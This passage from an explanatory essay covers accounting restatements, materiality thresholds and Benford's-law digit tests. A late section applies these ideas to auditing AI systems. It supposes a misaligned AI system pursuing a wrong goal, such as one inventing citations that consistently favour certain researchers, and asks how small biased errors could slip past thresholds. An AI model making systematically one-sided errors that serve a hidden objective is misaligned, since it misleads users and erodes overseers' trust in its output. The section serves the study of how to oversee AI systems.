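More recent figures show the same pattern in less detail. Ideagen, which runs the Audit Analytics database of restatements, reports in *Why are most restatements negative?* that 68% of restatements in 2022 lowered income. It is unclear whether that percentage counts restatements with no income effect, so it cannot be compared directly with the 52% or the 76% from the earlier decade. The 2024 edition of Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* gives an average effect of minus 16 million dollars for "more than half of the companies", apparently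 based on 2023 data. A later edition's summary of the 2025 data counts 391 restatements, the second-lowest total in 20 years, but gives no figure for direction.

Identified fraud is much too rare to produce this one-sided pattern. Scholz counted 234 restatements with signs of fraud, out of 10,479. Even if all 234 had income data and corrected inflated income, 74% of the other restatements with income data would still have lowered income. Fraud was also rare in the following decade, appearing in 3% of restatements according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, and in 7% of those serious enough to make the original accounts unreliable. However, these counts rely on public documents, and Scholz warns that they may miss some intentional misstatements. A better test would define intent more broadly and compare the direction of intentional and unintentional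 misstatements.

### Restatements sorted by likely intent

*The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (Hennes, Leone and Miller, 2008) introduced the best-known way of sorting restatements into errors and "irregularities", meaning intentional misstatements. The method classes a restatement as an irregularity if the company's announcement used words such as "fraud" or "irregularity", or if the SEC, the Department of Justice or the company's own audit committee investigated. All other restatements count as errors, and neither category depends on the direction of the misstatement.

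Gillette, Jayaraman and Zimmerman (2017), in *Accounting Restatements*, report that 24% of restatements were intentional and the rest unintentional, in a final sample of 630 firms. Fang (2021), in a letter to the SEC that reprints a 2017 study written with Allen Huang and Wenyu Wang, puts the intentional share at 26.4%. Counting by company-quarter raises the share in that study to 31%, with 5,268 quarters affected by intentional misstatements and 11,940 by errors. This is probably because frauds last longer. In the data that Scholz used, fraudulent restatements corrected an average of 2.9 years of accounts, compared with 1.7 years for the others.

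Hennes and colleagues checked their classifications against share prices and lawsuits. Share prices fell by 14% on average when a company announced an irregularity and by 2% when it announced an error. Most irregularities led to class action lawsuits alleging fraud, but only one error did. Investors and lawyers thus separated errors from irregularities in much the same way as the study. Their agreement is less independent than it looks, because they read the same announcements and heard about the same investigations. Fang and two co-authors describe intent under this method as "what the 'policeman' says".

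The likelihood ratio measures how much direction adds as evidence of intent. It is the share of income-lowering restatements among the irregularities divided by the share among the errors. The abstract of the 2008 paper reports neither share, so the ratio cannot be calculated from it, but the overall figures limit how large the ratio can be.

In the 2003 to 2012 data, 3,192 restatements changed income. Suppose that 24% of them, about 766, were intentional and that all of those corrected inflated income, which is the assumption most favourable to direction as a sign of intent. Of the remaining 2,426, 1,656 (68%) would also have lowered income. The likelihood ratio would then be 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5, so learning that a restatement lowered income would raise the probability that it was intentional from 24% to at most 32%.

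This calculation applies a percentage from one sample to another, and some frauds were surely counted as errors. But the result doesn't change much with the percentage. If 40% had been intentional, the upper limit would be about 1.7. The true ratio is probably lower than these limits, because some managers deliberately understate profit.

Callen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They studied 695 restatements due to accounting errors between 1986 and 2001, using "errors" in the looser accounting sense that includes deliberate ones. About 85% of those with a known effect lowered income, compared with 60% of restatements that followed a permitted change of accounting method. The SEC was involved in 181 of the 695 cases. The researchers expected these to reduce income more than the others, but found little difference, and in several categories the cases without the SEC had the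 larger negative effect. SEC involvement went with a substantially larger reduction only where revenue was the sole problem.

SEC involvement is a rough stand-in for intent, because the agency seems to choose its cases partly by topic. Callen and colleagues put the chance of SEC involvement at 57% for revenue restatements and 11% or less for every other category. Still, if direction were a strong sign of intent, the SEC cases should have differed more clearly in direction from the others.

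### Motive and weak accounting departments

A one-sided pattern of errors looks more suspicious when the company also had a reason to inflate its profit, and companies that restate often seem to have had one. About half of the companies in the data Scholz used had reported a loss before they restated. Callen and colleagues found that error restatements tend to cover periods when a company's profits were falling and were lower than its competitors'. Poor results could be a motive for inflating profit, but a struggling company may also have cut its accounting staff and so made more honest mistakes.

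Gillette and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities, which they call "malfeasance" and "optimal incompetence". Skilled accountants and good systems are expensive, so it can be sensible for a small or unprofitable company to spend less on them and accept more mistakes. But earlier researchers had treated small size and low profit as signs of a motive to cheat. Gillette and colleagues therefore needed a measure of how good the accounting department was that did not depend on the accounts being right.

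The researchers judged the strength of a company's accounting from the annual report it files with the SEC. They counted the spelling mistakes and the number of days before the legal deadline that the company filed, reasoning that a well-staffed department finishes early, and combined the two into a single score. Companies in the bottom tenth had a 7.3% chance of a restatement in the following year, compared with 5.7% for companies in the top tenth. When the researchers used differences and changes in the filing deadlines to test whether weak accounting causes restatements, the gap widened to 8.2% against 5.2% in one test and 8.2% against 4.5% in another.

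When Gillette and colleagues added the accounting resources score to their analysis, the apparent signs of motive weakened. The link between low profitability and restatements became about 13% weaker. For irregularities, the usual measures of incentive were no longer statistically significant as a group at the 5% level. At least part of what researchers had earlier attributed to motive may therefore have been due to understaffing.

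This does not clear the managers, because once the analysis included the incentive measures, accounting resources had no significant effect of their own on irregularities either. The data therefore don't show whether incentives or weak accounting explains the irregularities. Weak accounting was a strong predictor by itself only for honest errors. The two explanations also overlap, because a weak accounting department makes fraud less likely to come to light and so more tempting. The study also covers how often companies restate, not the direction of their errors. An understaffed department on its own should make mistakes in both directions, so a one-sided pattern still needs some further explanation, innocent or not.

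### Only detected misstatements are visible

Every figure in these studies comes from misstatements that somebody found. If people look harder for one kind than for the other, the ones they find will be one-sided even if the full set is not. Fang and co-authors mention that errors that raise income might be no more common than errors that lower it, and might appear more often in restatements because investors have more reason to look for them. Auditors also have more reason to look for overstatements, since missing an understatement carries much less legal risk. Ideagen notes that shareholders who sue over accounting errors often do so after a restatement has lowered income and the share price has dropped.

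The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose overstatements make up a share *p* of all misstatements, and people detect an overstatement with probability *d*<sub>1</sub> and an understatement with probability *d*<sub>2</sub>. Among the detected ones, the share of overstatements is

*p* *d*<sub>1</sub> / (*p* *d*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) *d*<sub>2</sub>).

If misstatements are equally likely to go in either direction, so that *p* is one half, and people detect 60% of overstatements but only 20% of understatements, then 75% of the detected misstatements will be overstatements. The 76% in the 2003 to 2012 data could arise the same way if overstatements were a little over three times as easy to detect as understatements. The 2022 figure of 68% would require a factor of about two, if it leaves out restatements with no effect. Nobody knows the real factor, but neither of these is absurd.

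The audit adjustments that Kinney and Martin reviewed have the same weakness. The overstatements were real and large, but it is unclear how many understatements the auditors missed. Managers also have their own reasons to point out understatements before the auditor arrives, which would leave fewer in the draft accounts. Differences in detection seem unlikely to explain the whole excess of overstatements, but the data cannot show how much they do explain.

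*The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, a *Management Science* paper, makes the general case that researchers should estimate the two probabilities separately. It proposes a model with two linked equations, one for whether a misstatement occurs and one for whether anyone later detects it, and uses the model to re-examine three earlier restatement studies. Such a model needs a factor that affects either occurrence or detection but not both, and the accuracy of its results depends on that assumption.

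Detection can depend on intent as well as on direction. Fang and co-authors found that intentional misstatements were harder to detect in industries where honest errors were common, which they call camouflage. Companies in these industries were also more likely to misstate on purpose. This pattern held up to an error rate of about 8% of companies in a quarter, well above the average of 2.9%.

For ordinary transactions, an auditor can remove much of the distortion by drawing a random sample and recalculating every item with the same care, whether a mistake would overstate or understate the amount. Restatement databases cannot provide such a sample, because they contain only the corrections that companies made.

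## How large must a one-sided error be before it matters?

A company's mistakes can clearly favor one direction and still be too small to affect anyone who reads its accounts. An auditor who finds such a pattern therefore also has to judge its size, using the concept of materiality. Materiality depends heavily on whether the mistakes cancel out or add up.

### The reasonable investor and the 5% rule

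The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material in securities law if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The test sets no numerical threshold, so whoever applies it has to work out what investors already knew about the company and whether the correct figure would have changed their picture of it.

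Auditors still need a number to decide how much to test, and the usual rule of thumb is 5% of income before tax. An earlier review, described in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019), found that six of the eight largest audit firms expect, suggest or require this percentage in their manuals. For a company that earns $40 million before tax, the threshold is $2 million. Under the manuals, auditors should also tolerate only 50 to 90% of the threshold in detected misstatements ($1.0 to $1.8 million here), because they will have missed others.

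The "clearly trivial" level, below which an auditor need not list a misstatement, is of a smaller order of magnitude than materiality. The PCAOB lets auditors set it in advance as a dollar amount, provided that misstatements below that amount could not be material even in combination, allowing for undetected misstatements.

### Why a small misstatement can be material

By the late 1990s, some companies were treating the 5% rule as an allowance. According to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complained that they "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then call the effect too small to matter. The agency's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), known as SAB 99. It sets out the staff's views and is not a rule, but accountants rely on it. The accounting firm Grant Thornton,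 for example, lists it as relevant guidance for evaluating errors.

The bulletin describes a company whose misstatements together overstate net income by 4%. Management and the auditor conclude that this is acceptable because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff disagree. They accept a percentage as a first step, but say that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

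The staff list nine circumstances that may make a small misstatement material:

- The item can be measured precisely, or it is an estimate with a known degree of imprecision.
- The misstatement masks a change in earnings or another trend.
- It hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts.
- It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse.
- It concerns a part of the business that management has described as important.
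- It affects compliance with regulations.
- It affects compliance with loan agreements or other contracts.
- It increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus.
- It conceals an unlawful transaction.

Whether a small misstatement matters can depend on its direction. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it really earned $0.99. Overstating earnings by one cent hides the shortfall. If the company had earned $1.05 and reported $1.04, the misstatement would be the same size, but there would be no shortfall to hide. An auditor who looks only at percentages would treat the two cases alike.

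The SEC staff also say that intent can be significant evidence that a misstatement is material, though they do not say that an intentional misstatement is automatically material. Managers who deliberately adjust profit by 2% presumably believe that investors will notice, and managers usually know what their investors look at. The staff think that investors would want to know if management could move every reported profit figure up or down within a margin of its choosing.

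Even an immaterial misstatement may be unlawful if it is intentional. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", a standard that does not depend on materiality. According to the bulletin, senior managers are unlikely ever to be acting reasonably if they leave known misstatements in place to manage earnings. By contrast, insignificant misstatements that arise from "the operation of systems or recurring processes" will generally not breach the standard.

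In the SEC's *Assessing Materiality* (2022), staff of its chief accountant's office report that some companies argued their errors were immaterial because many others had made the same ones, so nobody could have meant to mislead. These companies included SPACs, the shell companies behind the large cluster of restatements in 2021. The staff were not persuaded. An honest mistake can mislead an investor as much as a deliberate one, so a lack of intent is no evidence that an error is small enough to ignore.

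### Errors carried over from earlier years

A small error that recurs every year can build up until it is material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) deals with this problem. In its main example, a company overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years, so its balance sheet is wrong by $100 at the end.

Companies had been measuring such errors in two ways. Let *b*<sub>*t*</sub> be the error in the balance sheet at the end of year *t*. The "rollover" method counts only the part that arose that year, *b*<sub>*t*</sub> − *b*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, which here is 100 − 80 = $20. The "iron curtain" method counts the whole error, *b*<sub>*t*</sub>, which is $100. If anything above $50 were material, a company using only the rollover method would find no material error in any year, while the error in the balance sheet kept growing.

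The iron curtain method has a different weakness. Suppose the company removes the entire $100 from the liability in year five. The balance sheet is then correct, so the error under this method is zero. But the removal also lowers year five's expenses by $100, and only $20 of that belongs to the year, so expenses are $80 too low. The SEC staff therefore expect companies to use both methods and to correct the accounts if the error is material under either. If the $80 would be material in year five, the company should instead correct the earlier years' figures, which it can do the next time it publishes them.

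The yearly $20 errors add up to $100 after five years only because they all go the same way. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the balance sheet would typically be wrong by about 20 × √5, or $45.

The bulletin's second example shows that an auditor can misread the direction of errors by looking at a single year. A company records $110 of next year's sales too early, and a year later it does the same with $50. Both mistakes make the company look better at the year-end. Yet revenue in the second year is $60 too low, because the company had already recorded $110 of that year's sales in the first year and added only $50 from the third. An auditor who saw only the second year's revenue would conclude that the company was being cautious.

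### Ten thousand mistakes of $100

Direction matters even more when there are many small mistakes in one year. Suppose a company's billing software makes 10,000 independent mistakes of $100 each. The company earns $1.6 million before tax, so the 5% rule gives a threshold of $80,000, and the auditor has set the clearly trivial level at $2,000.

If each mistake favours the company with probability *p*, the net effect of *n* mistakes of size *a* has an expected value of *na*(2*p* − 1) and a standard deviation of 2*a*√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

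| Mistakes in the company's favour | Expected net effect | Standard deviation | Compared with the $80,000 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, at random | $0 | $10,000 | Far below |
| 55% | $100,000 | $9,950 | Probably above |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $0 | More than 12 times as large |

If each mistake is equally likely to go either way, the mistakes typically net to about $10,000 in one direction or the other, which is 0.6% of profit. If each has a 55% chance of going in one direction, the expected total is $100,000, or 6.3% of profit. If every mistake favours the company, the total is more than half its profit. In all three cases, an auditor who compared each mistake with the $2,000 limit would list none of them.

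The PCAOB's condition about combinations should prevent this, but only if the auditor allows for direction when setting the limit. Suppose the auditor expects up to 10,000 small mistakes and wants their total to stay below $80,000. If their signs are random, the total will rarely exceed two standard deviations, so a limit of $400 per mistake is low enough (2 × 400 × √10,000 = 80,000). If they might all go the same way, the limit has to be $8. An auditor who wrongly assumes that small mistakes cancel could set the limit 50 times too high.

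Sampling is much better at revealing a strong lean than a weak one. Suppose the 10,000 mistakes are spread over 100,000 invoices and the auditor checks a random 1,000, counting even small mistakes. The sample will contain about 100 mistakes. If all of them favour the company, they add up to about $10,000, and the auditor can project a total of about $1 million. With a 55% lean, the expected net effect in the sample is $1,000, but its standard deviation is also about $1,000. The expected projection is then $100,000, with a standard error of about $100,000, so the auditor could easily miss a material total. Recalculating every invoice by computer would avoid the problem, provided the correct price is on record.

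Netting also hides the harm to individual customers when errors are random. The company's profit is nearly right, but about 5,000 customers have each paid $100 too much, a total of about $500,000. Those customers gain nothing from the 5,000 others who paid too little. Similarly, under SAB 99, auditors must first consider each misstatement in the accounts separately. An equal overstatement of expenses does not excuse a material overstatement of revenue, even though profit comes out right.

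### How auditors and managers apply the thresholds

Auditors apply the 5% rule more loosely than the manuals suggest. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) examined the thresholds that auditors had used, as reported to the PCAOB during its inspections. The thresholds depended on income, revenue and assets, and the weight of each varied with the client's circumstances, such as its performance.

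Choudhary and colleagues then measured how close each threshold was to the high end of the normal range for such a client. Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours and proposed smaller adjustments, and in extreme cases their clients restated their accounts more often. The adjustments were probably smaller because an auditor with a high threshold tests less and so finds less, not because these clients had better accounts. The number of adjustments available for a study of their direction therefore depends partly on the auditor's threshold.

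Managers also judge materiality when they discover errors in accounts they have already published. Acito and colleagues read the explanations companies gave in response to 108 SEC letters about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In most cases, managers had judged the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings. In half of the explanations, at least one period's earnings were wrong by 23.7% or more.

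Many of these judgments had a reasonable basis. If a company barely breaks even in one quarter, a tiny error can be a large percentage of its profit. Unusually low earnings accounted for about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5%. But the researchers compared managers' claims of abnormally low earnings with other periods and found 17 to 26% of the claims suspect. The SEC challenged none of those claims, and it explicitly disputed the size of the error in only 6.4% of cases. In about 40% of the explanations, companies admitted that at least one of the nine SAB 99 factors pointed towards materiality but still concluded that the error was immaterial. The SEC tends to ask about large and complicated errors, so these figures describe difficult cases rather than typical ones.

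If managers judge an error immaterial, the company can avoid a formal restatement and the bad publicity. It can instead make a "revision", which corrects the old figures in the next accounts without a separate warning to investors. Revisions rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, according to the SEC's 2022 statement. Better accounting could explain much of that rise, since it would leave fewer serious errors to correct, but SEC staff also saw analyses that appeared biased towards finding errors immaterial. Executives can lose part of their pay after a restatement, so the people who decide whether a one-sided error matters may have a financial reason to conclude that it doesn't.

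Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021), in *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, found that errors managers call immaterial predicted later errors, both material and immaterial, as well as weaknesses in the company's internal controls. The study covered 3,559 corrections between October 2008 and December 2015, according to the Eller College of Management's *Research from the Eller College Shows Immaterial Errors Point to Control Deficiencies* (2021). Over that period, the frequency of corrections of immaterial errors rose from 4% to more than 10%, while that of material errors fell from 3.2% to 1.5%.

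Share prices fell modestly when companies announced these corrections, and fell further when the correction reduced income. Investors may have cared about the amounts themselves, in which case some of the errors were arguably material. They may also have taken the errors as a sign of poor controls. Either way, an auditor who discards small errors loses useful evidence about the company.

*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2022), by the same researchers, examined adjustments that auditors proposed and management "waived", or declined to make. It linked waiving to material misstatements in the accounts and to incentives to meet or beat earnings targets. In the year after a waiver, auditors worked more, charged more and proposed larger adjustments. These findings fit the concern about selective correction, although a company with weak accounting may simply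 have more misstatements and more adjustments to waive. The link to earnings targets is harder to explain by weak accounting alone, but it does not show that any particular manager meant to mislead.

### What a threshold for an AI system's mistakes would need

Setting a materiality threshold for an AI system first requires a unit for adding up its mistakes. For a system that pays invoices, the unit can be dollars. Mistakes in answering medical questions are harder to add up, because a missed illness and an unnecessary test are different harms and one does not cancel the other. Even with invoices, it would be sensible to report both the net total, which shows how far the errors favor one direction, and the gross total, which shows how much went wrong for the people affected.

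Setting the threshold also requires choosing a user whose decisions define what matters. Accountants have agreed on the reasonable investor, who is deciding whether to buy or sell, but the users of an AI system want different things from it. If a company's software overcharges half its customers and undercharges the rest, its profit may hardly change, but a $100 overcharge would matter a great deal to a customer who can barely pay the bill. A threshold set for the company would be far too high for that customer.

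Choosing the period over which to add up mistakes raises the problem that SAB 108 addresses. Developers update AI systems often, and an evaluator who starts a new count with each version is in effect using the rollover method. A lean that is negligible in every version could still add up to a large sum over two years. The count would also have to include every organisation that uses the system. Suppose 100 companies share the billing software with the 55% lean, and each sees 100 of the 10,000 mistakes. The expected net effect at each company is $1,000, about the same as its standard deviation, so no company could distinguish the lean from chance. If the vendor pooled the records, the expected total would be ten times the standard deviation.

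A lower limit for suspected intent is the hardest part to apply to AI systems. SAB 99 treats a manager's intention as evidence of materiality because the manager knows what investors care about. A misaligned AI system's objective gives no such evidence, since it may have nothing to do with what users value. The better reason for a lower limit is that a wrong aim casts doubt on the rest of the output, which is also why auditors take small frauds seriously. For example, an evaluator might treat a total error of $80,000 as serious whatever its cause, but lower the limit to $8,000 if other evidence suggests that the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

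That evidence would have to include more than the lean, or the evaluator would count the same pattern twice, once as a sign of a wrong objective and again as grounds for the stricter limit. A lean could still justify investigating at a lower amount, because investigating costs much less than withdrawing a system. SAB 99's leniency towards errors from "systems or recurring processes" would also need rethinking. Almost every mistake an AI system makes is of that kind, so an evaluator who copied the rule would excuse small mistakes before asking what caused them.

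Proposals for auditing AI developers have not settled these questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for outside experts to audit the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They borrow much from financial auditing, including levels of assurance and the distinction between error and fraud. They often use the word "material", for example to describe changes to a system that should trigger a new review, but they set no threshold and acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large such a change must be. They add that, in current assessments, the level of acceptable risk varies substantially between organisations and the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit.

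Even with an agreed threshold for changes, an auditor would not know how many small mistakes are too many. The plan also sets no lower threshold for errors that a system is suspected of making intentionally. Brundage and colleagues use "fraud" to mean deception by the company, and they group systems that pursue the wrong goal with systems that are merely unreliable under "unintended system behavior".

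The plan focuses mainly on severe harm. It compares its risk categories with 300 recent cases from a public database of AI incidents, and some of the cases that fell outside the categories had done no very significant harm, such as made-up citations in a book on machine learning. Excluding one such book is reasonable, but if a model invented citations in thousands of books and most of those citations favoured the same group of researchers, each book would still be excluded when judged alone. The continuous monitoring that the plan recommends could keep a running total of such errors, but someone would still have to decide how large a total is acceptable.

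## What can digit tests based on Benford's law reveal?

An auditor has to know the correct figure to decide whether a mistake favours the company, and in a large ledger that usually means checking a sample by hand. Digit tests compare how often each digit appears with how often it should appear under Benford's law. They need only the recorded figures, so an auditor can run one on every entry with a spreadsheet. However, the usual version of the test doesn't show whether mistakes make the figures too high or too low, and it can miss cases where every figure in the ledger has been greatly inflated.

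### Why low first digits are more common

Benford's law is the rule that in many natural sets of numbers the first digit is *d* with probability

*P*(*d*) = log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*).

By this formula, 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1 and only 4.6% begin with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881, when he saw that the early pages of logarithm books, which cover numbers starting with 1, were the most worn. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed it in 1938 on 20 sets of data, including river areas, populations and death rates.

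Jordan and Clark (2022), in *Do Financial Items ... Adhere to Benford’s Law of First Digits?*, explain the pattern with the example of a company whose sales grow by 6% a year. Sales take 11.9 years to grow from $1 million to $2 million, but only 1.8 years to grow from $9 million to $10 million. Growing from $1 million to $10 million takes 39.5 years, and the first digit is 1 for 30.1% of that time.

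The reasoning also works for numbers that don't grow. Write a positive number as 10<sup>*k*+*u*</sup>, where *k* is a whole number and *u* is at least 0 and less than 1. Then *k* determines where the decimal point goes, and *u* determines the digits. The first digit is *d* when *u* lies between log<sub>10</sub> *d* and log<sub>10</sub>(*d* + 1), an interval of length log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*). Benford's law follows if *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Amounts that range from a few dollars to several million come close to meeting this condition, because they span several powers of ten and the irregularities tend to average out. Adult heights in centimetres don't meet it, because nearly all start with 1.

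Linville's *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis* repeats conditions from earlier work for data tested against Benford's law. The numbers should measure the size of similar things, have no built-in limit except zero, and not be labels such as telephone numbers. Sales invoices usually meet these conditions, but votes counted by district often don't. According to a 2020 summary by the accounting researcher Nigrini, a newspaper article on election fraud concluded that first-digit tests are not valid for American elections because voting precincts are almost equal in size.

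### Running the test

Linville asked 101 graduate accounting students to make up invoice amounts. None of them claimed to know Benford's law. Their 2,525 amounts had these first digits:

| First digit | Share under Benford's law | Expected number | Students' number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 760 | 668 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 445 | 381 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 315 | 256 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 245 | 244 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 200 | 235 |
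| 6 | 6.7% | 169 | 212 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 146 | 208 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 129 | 179 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 116 | 142 |

The students used too few low digits and too many high ones. Auditors usually measure the gap with chi-squared (χ²) or the mean absolute deviation (MAD). Cerqueti and Lupi (2022), in *Severe Testing of Benford's Law*, give the formulas. If *n* is the number of amounts, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> the observed share of digit *i* and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> its share under Benford's law, then

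χ² = *n* Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / *b*<sub>*i*</sub>

MAD = (1/9) Σ |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>|

For the students' amounts, chi-squared is about 100. In data that follow Benford's law, it exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The MAD is 0.019, so the digits' shares differ from Benford's law by 1.9 percentage points on average. Under Nigrini's widely used cut-offs, anything above 0.015 counts as not conforming.

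A useful digit test must detect false invoices among genuine ones, so Linville mixed the invented amounts with clean data that matched the law exactly, and tested each digit separately at the 5% level. The test detected the invented amounts when they made up 14.3% of the total, but not at 12.5%, when 2,525 of the 20,200 invoices were false. Linville's clean data lacked the random variation around the law found in real ledgers, so the limit in practice could be somewhat different.

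When the test finds something unusual, the auditor still has to examine the entries. Nigrini shows how to do this in the Journal of Accountancy's *Using Benford's Law to reveal journal entry irregularities* (2022), with 189,470 invoices worth $490 million that an electricity company processed over 16 months. He tested the first two digits of each amount, ignoring minus signs and leading zeros, so 1,805, 0.018 and −1.80 all count as 18. Testing two digits instead of one gives the auditor a smaller group of entries to check.

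Amounts beginning with 50, 11, 10 and 98 stood out most. The spike at 50 contained 6,022 payments of exactly $50, which were deposit refunds to customers who had cancelled their service. The spike at 11 came mainly from 2,263 invoices for $1,153.35 from two vendors, and the one at 98 from 1,010 invoices for $988.35. None of the spikes came from vendor fraud, but the company could have paid some of the many identical invoices twice by mistake.

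Digit tests are better at finding frauds that use a narrow range of amounts. At HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, staff covered shortfalls in profit with about half a million false entries a year, all below the $5,000 at which the auditors began testing. Nigrini imitated this by adding 49,000 amounts between $2,000 and $4,999 to 493,621 genuine entries from 29 organisations. The leading digit pairs from 20 to 49 then appeared too often, and most others too rarely. To measure this, Nigrini counts "runs", unbroken stretches of pairs that are all above or all below their expected share. He regards 35 or fewer runs as suspicious, and the false entries cut the number from 37 to 19.

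HealthSouth's false entries were made to raise profit, but the simulated test detects only the narrow range of their amounts. The graph would have looked the same if the entries had lowered profit.

### Too few numbers, or too many

A deviation from Benford's law that is undetectable in a small set of numbers can be obvious in a large one. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, starts with numbers that follow the law and replaces some of them with numbers whose first digit is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9. The table shows the share that must be replaced for the chi-squared statistic, on average, to reach the 5% significance level.

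| Numbers in the set | Share replaced |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39.14% |
| 1,000 | 13.23% |
| 10,000 | 4.28% |
| 100,000 | 1.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.43% |

The replaced numbers add to chi-squared in proportion to *n* times the square of their share. With a set 100 times as large, the test can therefore detect a share roughly one tenth as large.

People who invent numbers may be even harder to catch than the table suggests, because they don't use all first digits equally often. Linville's students used 1 far more often than 9. A set of 100 invented amounts with the students' digit shares would have an average chi-squared of only about 13, so the test would usually miss it.

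With a million numbers, the chi-squared test flags even small deviations from Benford's law. Oklahoma's state expenses for 2011 contain 980,190 amounts, and their chi-squared is 978, more than 60 times the 5% threshold. Cano-Rodríguez calculates that replacing about 5% of the numbers in a set that follows Benford's law would produce the same deviation. Round prices and repeated payments could easily explain a deviation of that size.

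Nigrini recommended the MAD because its formula does not contain the sample size, *n*, but Cerqueti and Lupi show that its value still depends on *n*. Data that follow Benford's law have a MAD of about 0.235/√*n* on average, simply because of random variation. For 100 numbers that is 0.0235, so a set that follows the law would typically fail the 0.015 cut-off. For 10,000 numbers it is 0.00235, and in Cano-Rodríguez's simulations about a quarter of the numbers had to change before the MAD reached 0.015. A fixed cut-off is therefore too strict for small sets and too lenient for large ones.

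### Why a uniform inflation is invisible

Suppose a company raises every amount in its ledger by 5%. Multiplying an amount by 1.05 adds log<sub>10</sub> 1.05, or about 0.0212, to its logarithm, so *u* rises by the same amount. If that takes *u* to 1 or more, *u* drops by 1, as when $9,800 becomes $10,290. This moves every value of *u* the same distance around a circle. If *u* was equally likely to be anywhere on the circle before, it still is, so the digit frequencies don't change.

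If 100,000 invoices that follow Benford's law were all inflated by 5%, about 2,119 would change their first digit from 1 to 2, another 2,119 from 2 to 3, and so on up to 2,119 from 9 to 1. Each digit would gain as many invoices as it lost, so the first-digit frequencies would stay the same. On a ledger of $490 million, like the electricity company's, the inflation would come to $24.5 million.

The test would also miss a 5% cut or a 50% increase. If the company inflates only a random third of its invoices, the changed and unchanged invoices both follow Benford's law, and so does the whole ledger. The test might detect the manipulation only if the size of the change, or the choice of invoices, depends on the digits.

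Real ledgers follow Benford's law only roughly, and their departures from it can reveal that amounts have been inflated. If every amount were inflated by 5%, the electricity company's $50 refunds would become $52.50, and the spike at 50 would move to 52. An auditor who knew that the deposit was $50 would notice the change, but digit tests were supposed to work without knowledge of the correct figure.

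First-digit tests can also miss large changes to individual entries. Nigrini points out that someone can raise $1,510, $2,204 and $3,100 by 28.5% each without changing any of their first digits. A ledger can therefore pass the test even if every figure is wrong in the company's favour, which is a serious limitation for an auditor interested in direction. The test also produces false alarms, because a ledger with thousands of legitimate $50 refunds fails it.

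### Rounding tests do show direction

Digit tests can show the direction of misstatements when people have a reason to push figures past a particular point. A profit of $2.01 million looks better than one of $1.98 million, although it is only 1.5% larger. If managers nudge profits past such points, the second digit will be 9 too rarely and 0 too often. Under Benford's law, the second digit should be 0 in 11.97% of numbers and 9 in 8.50%.

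*Anomalies in Income Numbers* (Carslaw, 1988) found too many zeros and too few nines in the profits of New Zealand companies. *Unusual Patterns in Reported Earnings* (Thomas, 1989) found the same pattern in American profits and the reverse in losses. A loss of $1.98 million looks better than one of $2.01 million, so both patterns make the company look better. A preference for round numbers alone would not explain this, because it would also lead companies to round down profits that were just above a round number.

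Earnings per share have a similar threshold, because companies usually report them to the nearest cent. Earnings of 12.4 cents round down to 12, while 12.5 cents round up to 13, so an extra tenth of a cent can add a whole cent to the published figure. Grundfest and Malenko found in *Quadrophobia* that the digit 4 is unusually rare in the tenths place.

These patterns are evidence that some figures were steered, but they are faint. Among 1,000 profits, about 120 should have 0 as their second digit and 85 should have 9. If managers raised a fifth of the profits with a 9 just enough to turn it into a 0, the counts would change to about 137 and 68, each less than two standard deviations from its expected value. Researchers can find the pattern by pooling many companies, but no company has published enough annual profits to be tested alone. A surplus of zeros also does not identify the managers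 responsible or show whether they broke an accounting rule.

### The dispute over company accounts

A company publishes only one profit figure a year, but its annual accounts contain over a hundred numbers. *Financial statement errors* (Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen, 2015) proposed using all of them. Its financial statement divergence (FSD) score is the mean absolute deviation (MAD) between the first-digit frequencies in a company's accounts for one year and those predicted by Benford's law. A high score is supposed to indicate more errors.

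The paper also found that misstated accounts moved closer to Benford's law once the companies had corrected them. Columbia Business School promoted the score as a predictor of SEC enforcement that was available for virtually every company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Using Benford's Law to Assess Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) told audit committees that the score, along with digit tests on accounts with thousands or millions of entries, might give early warning of misstatements.

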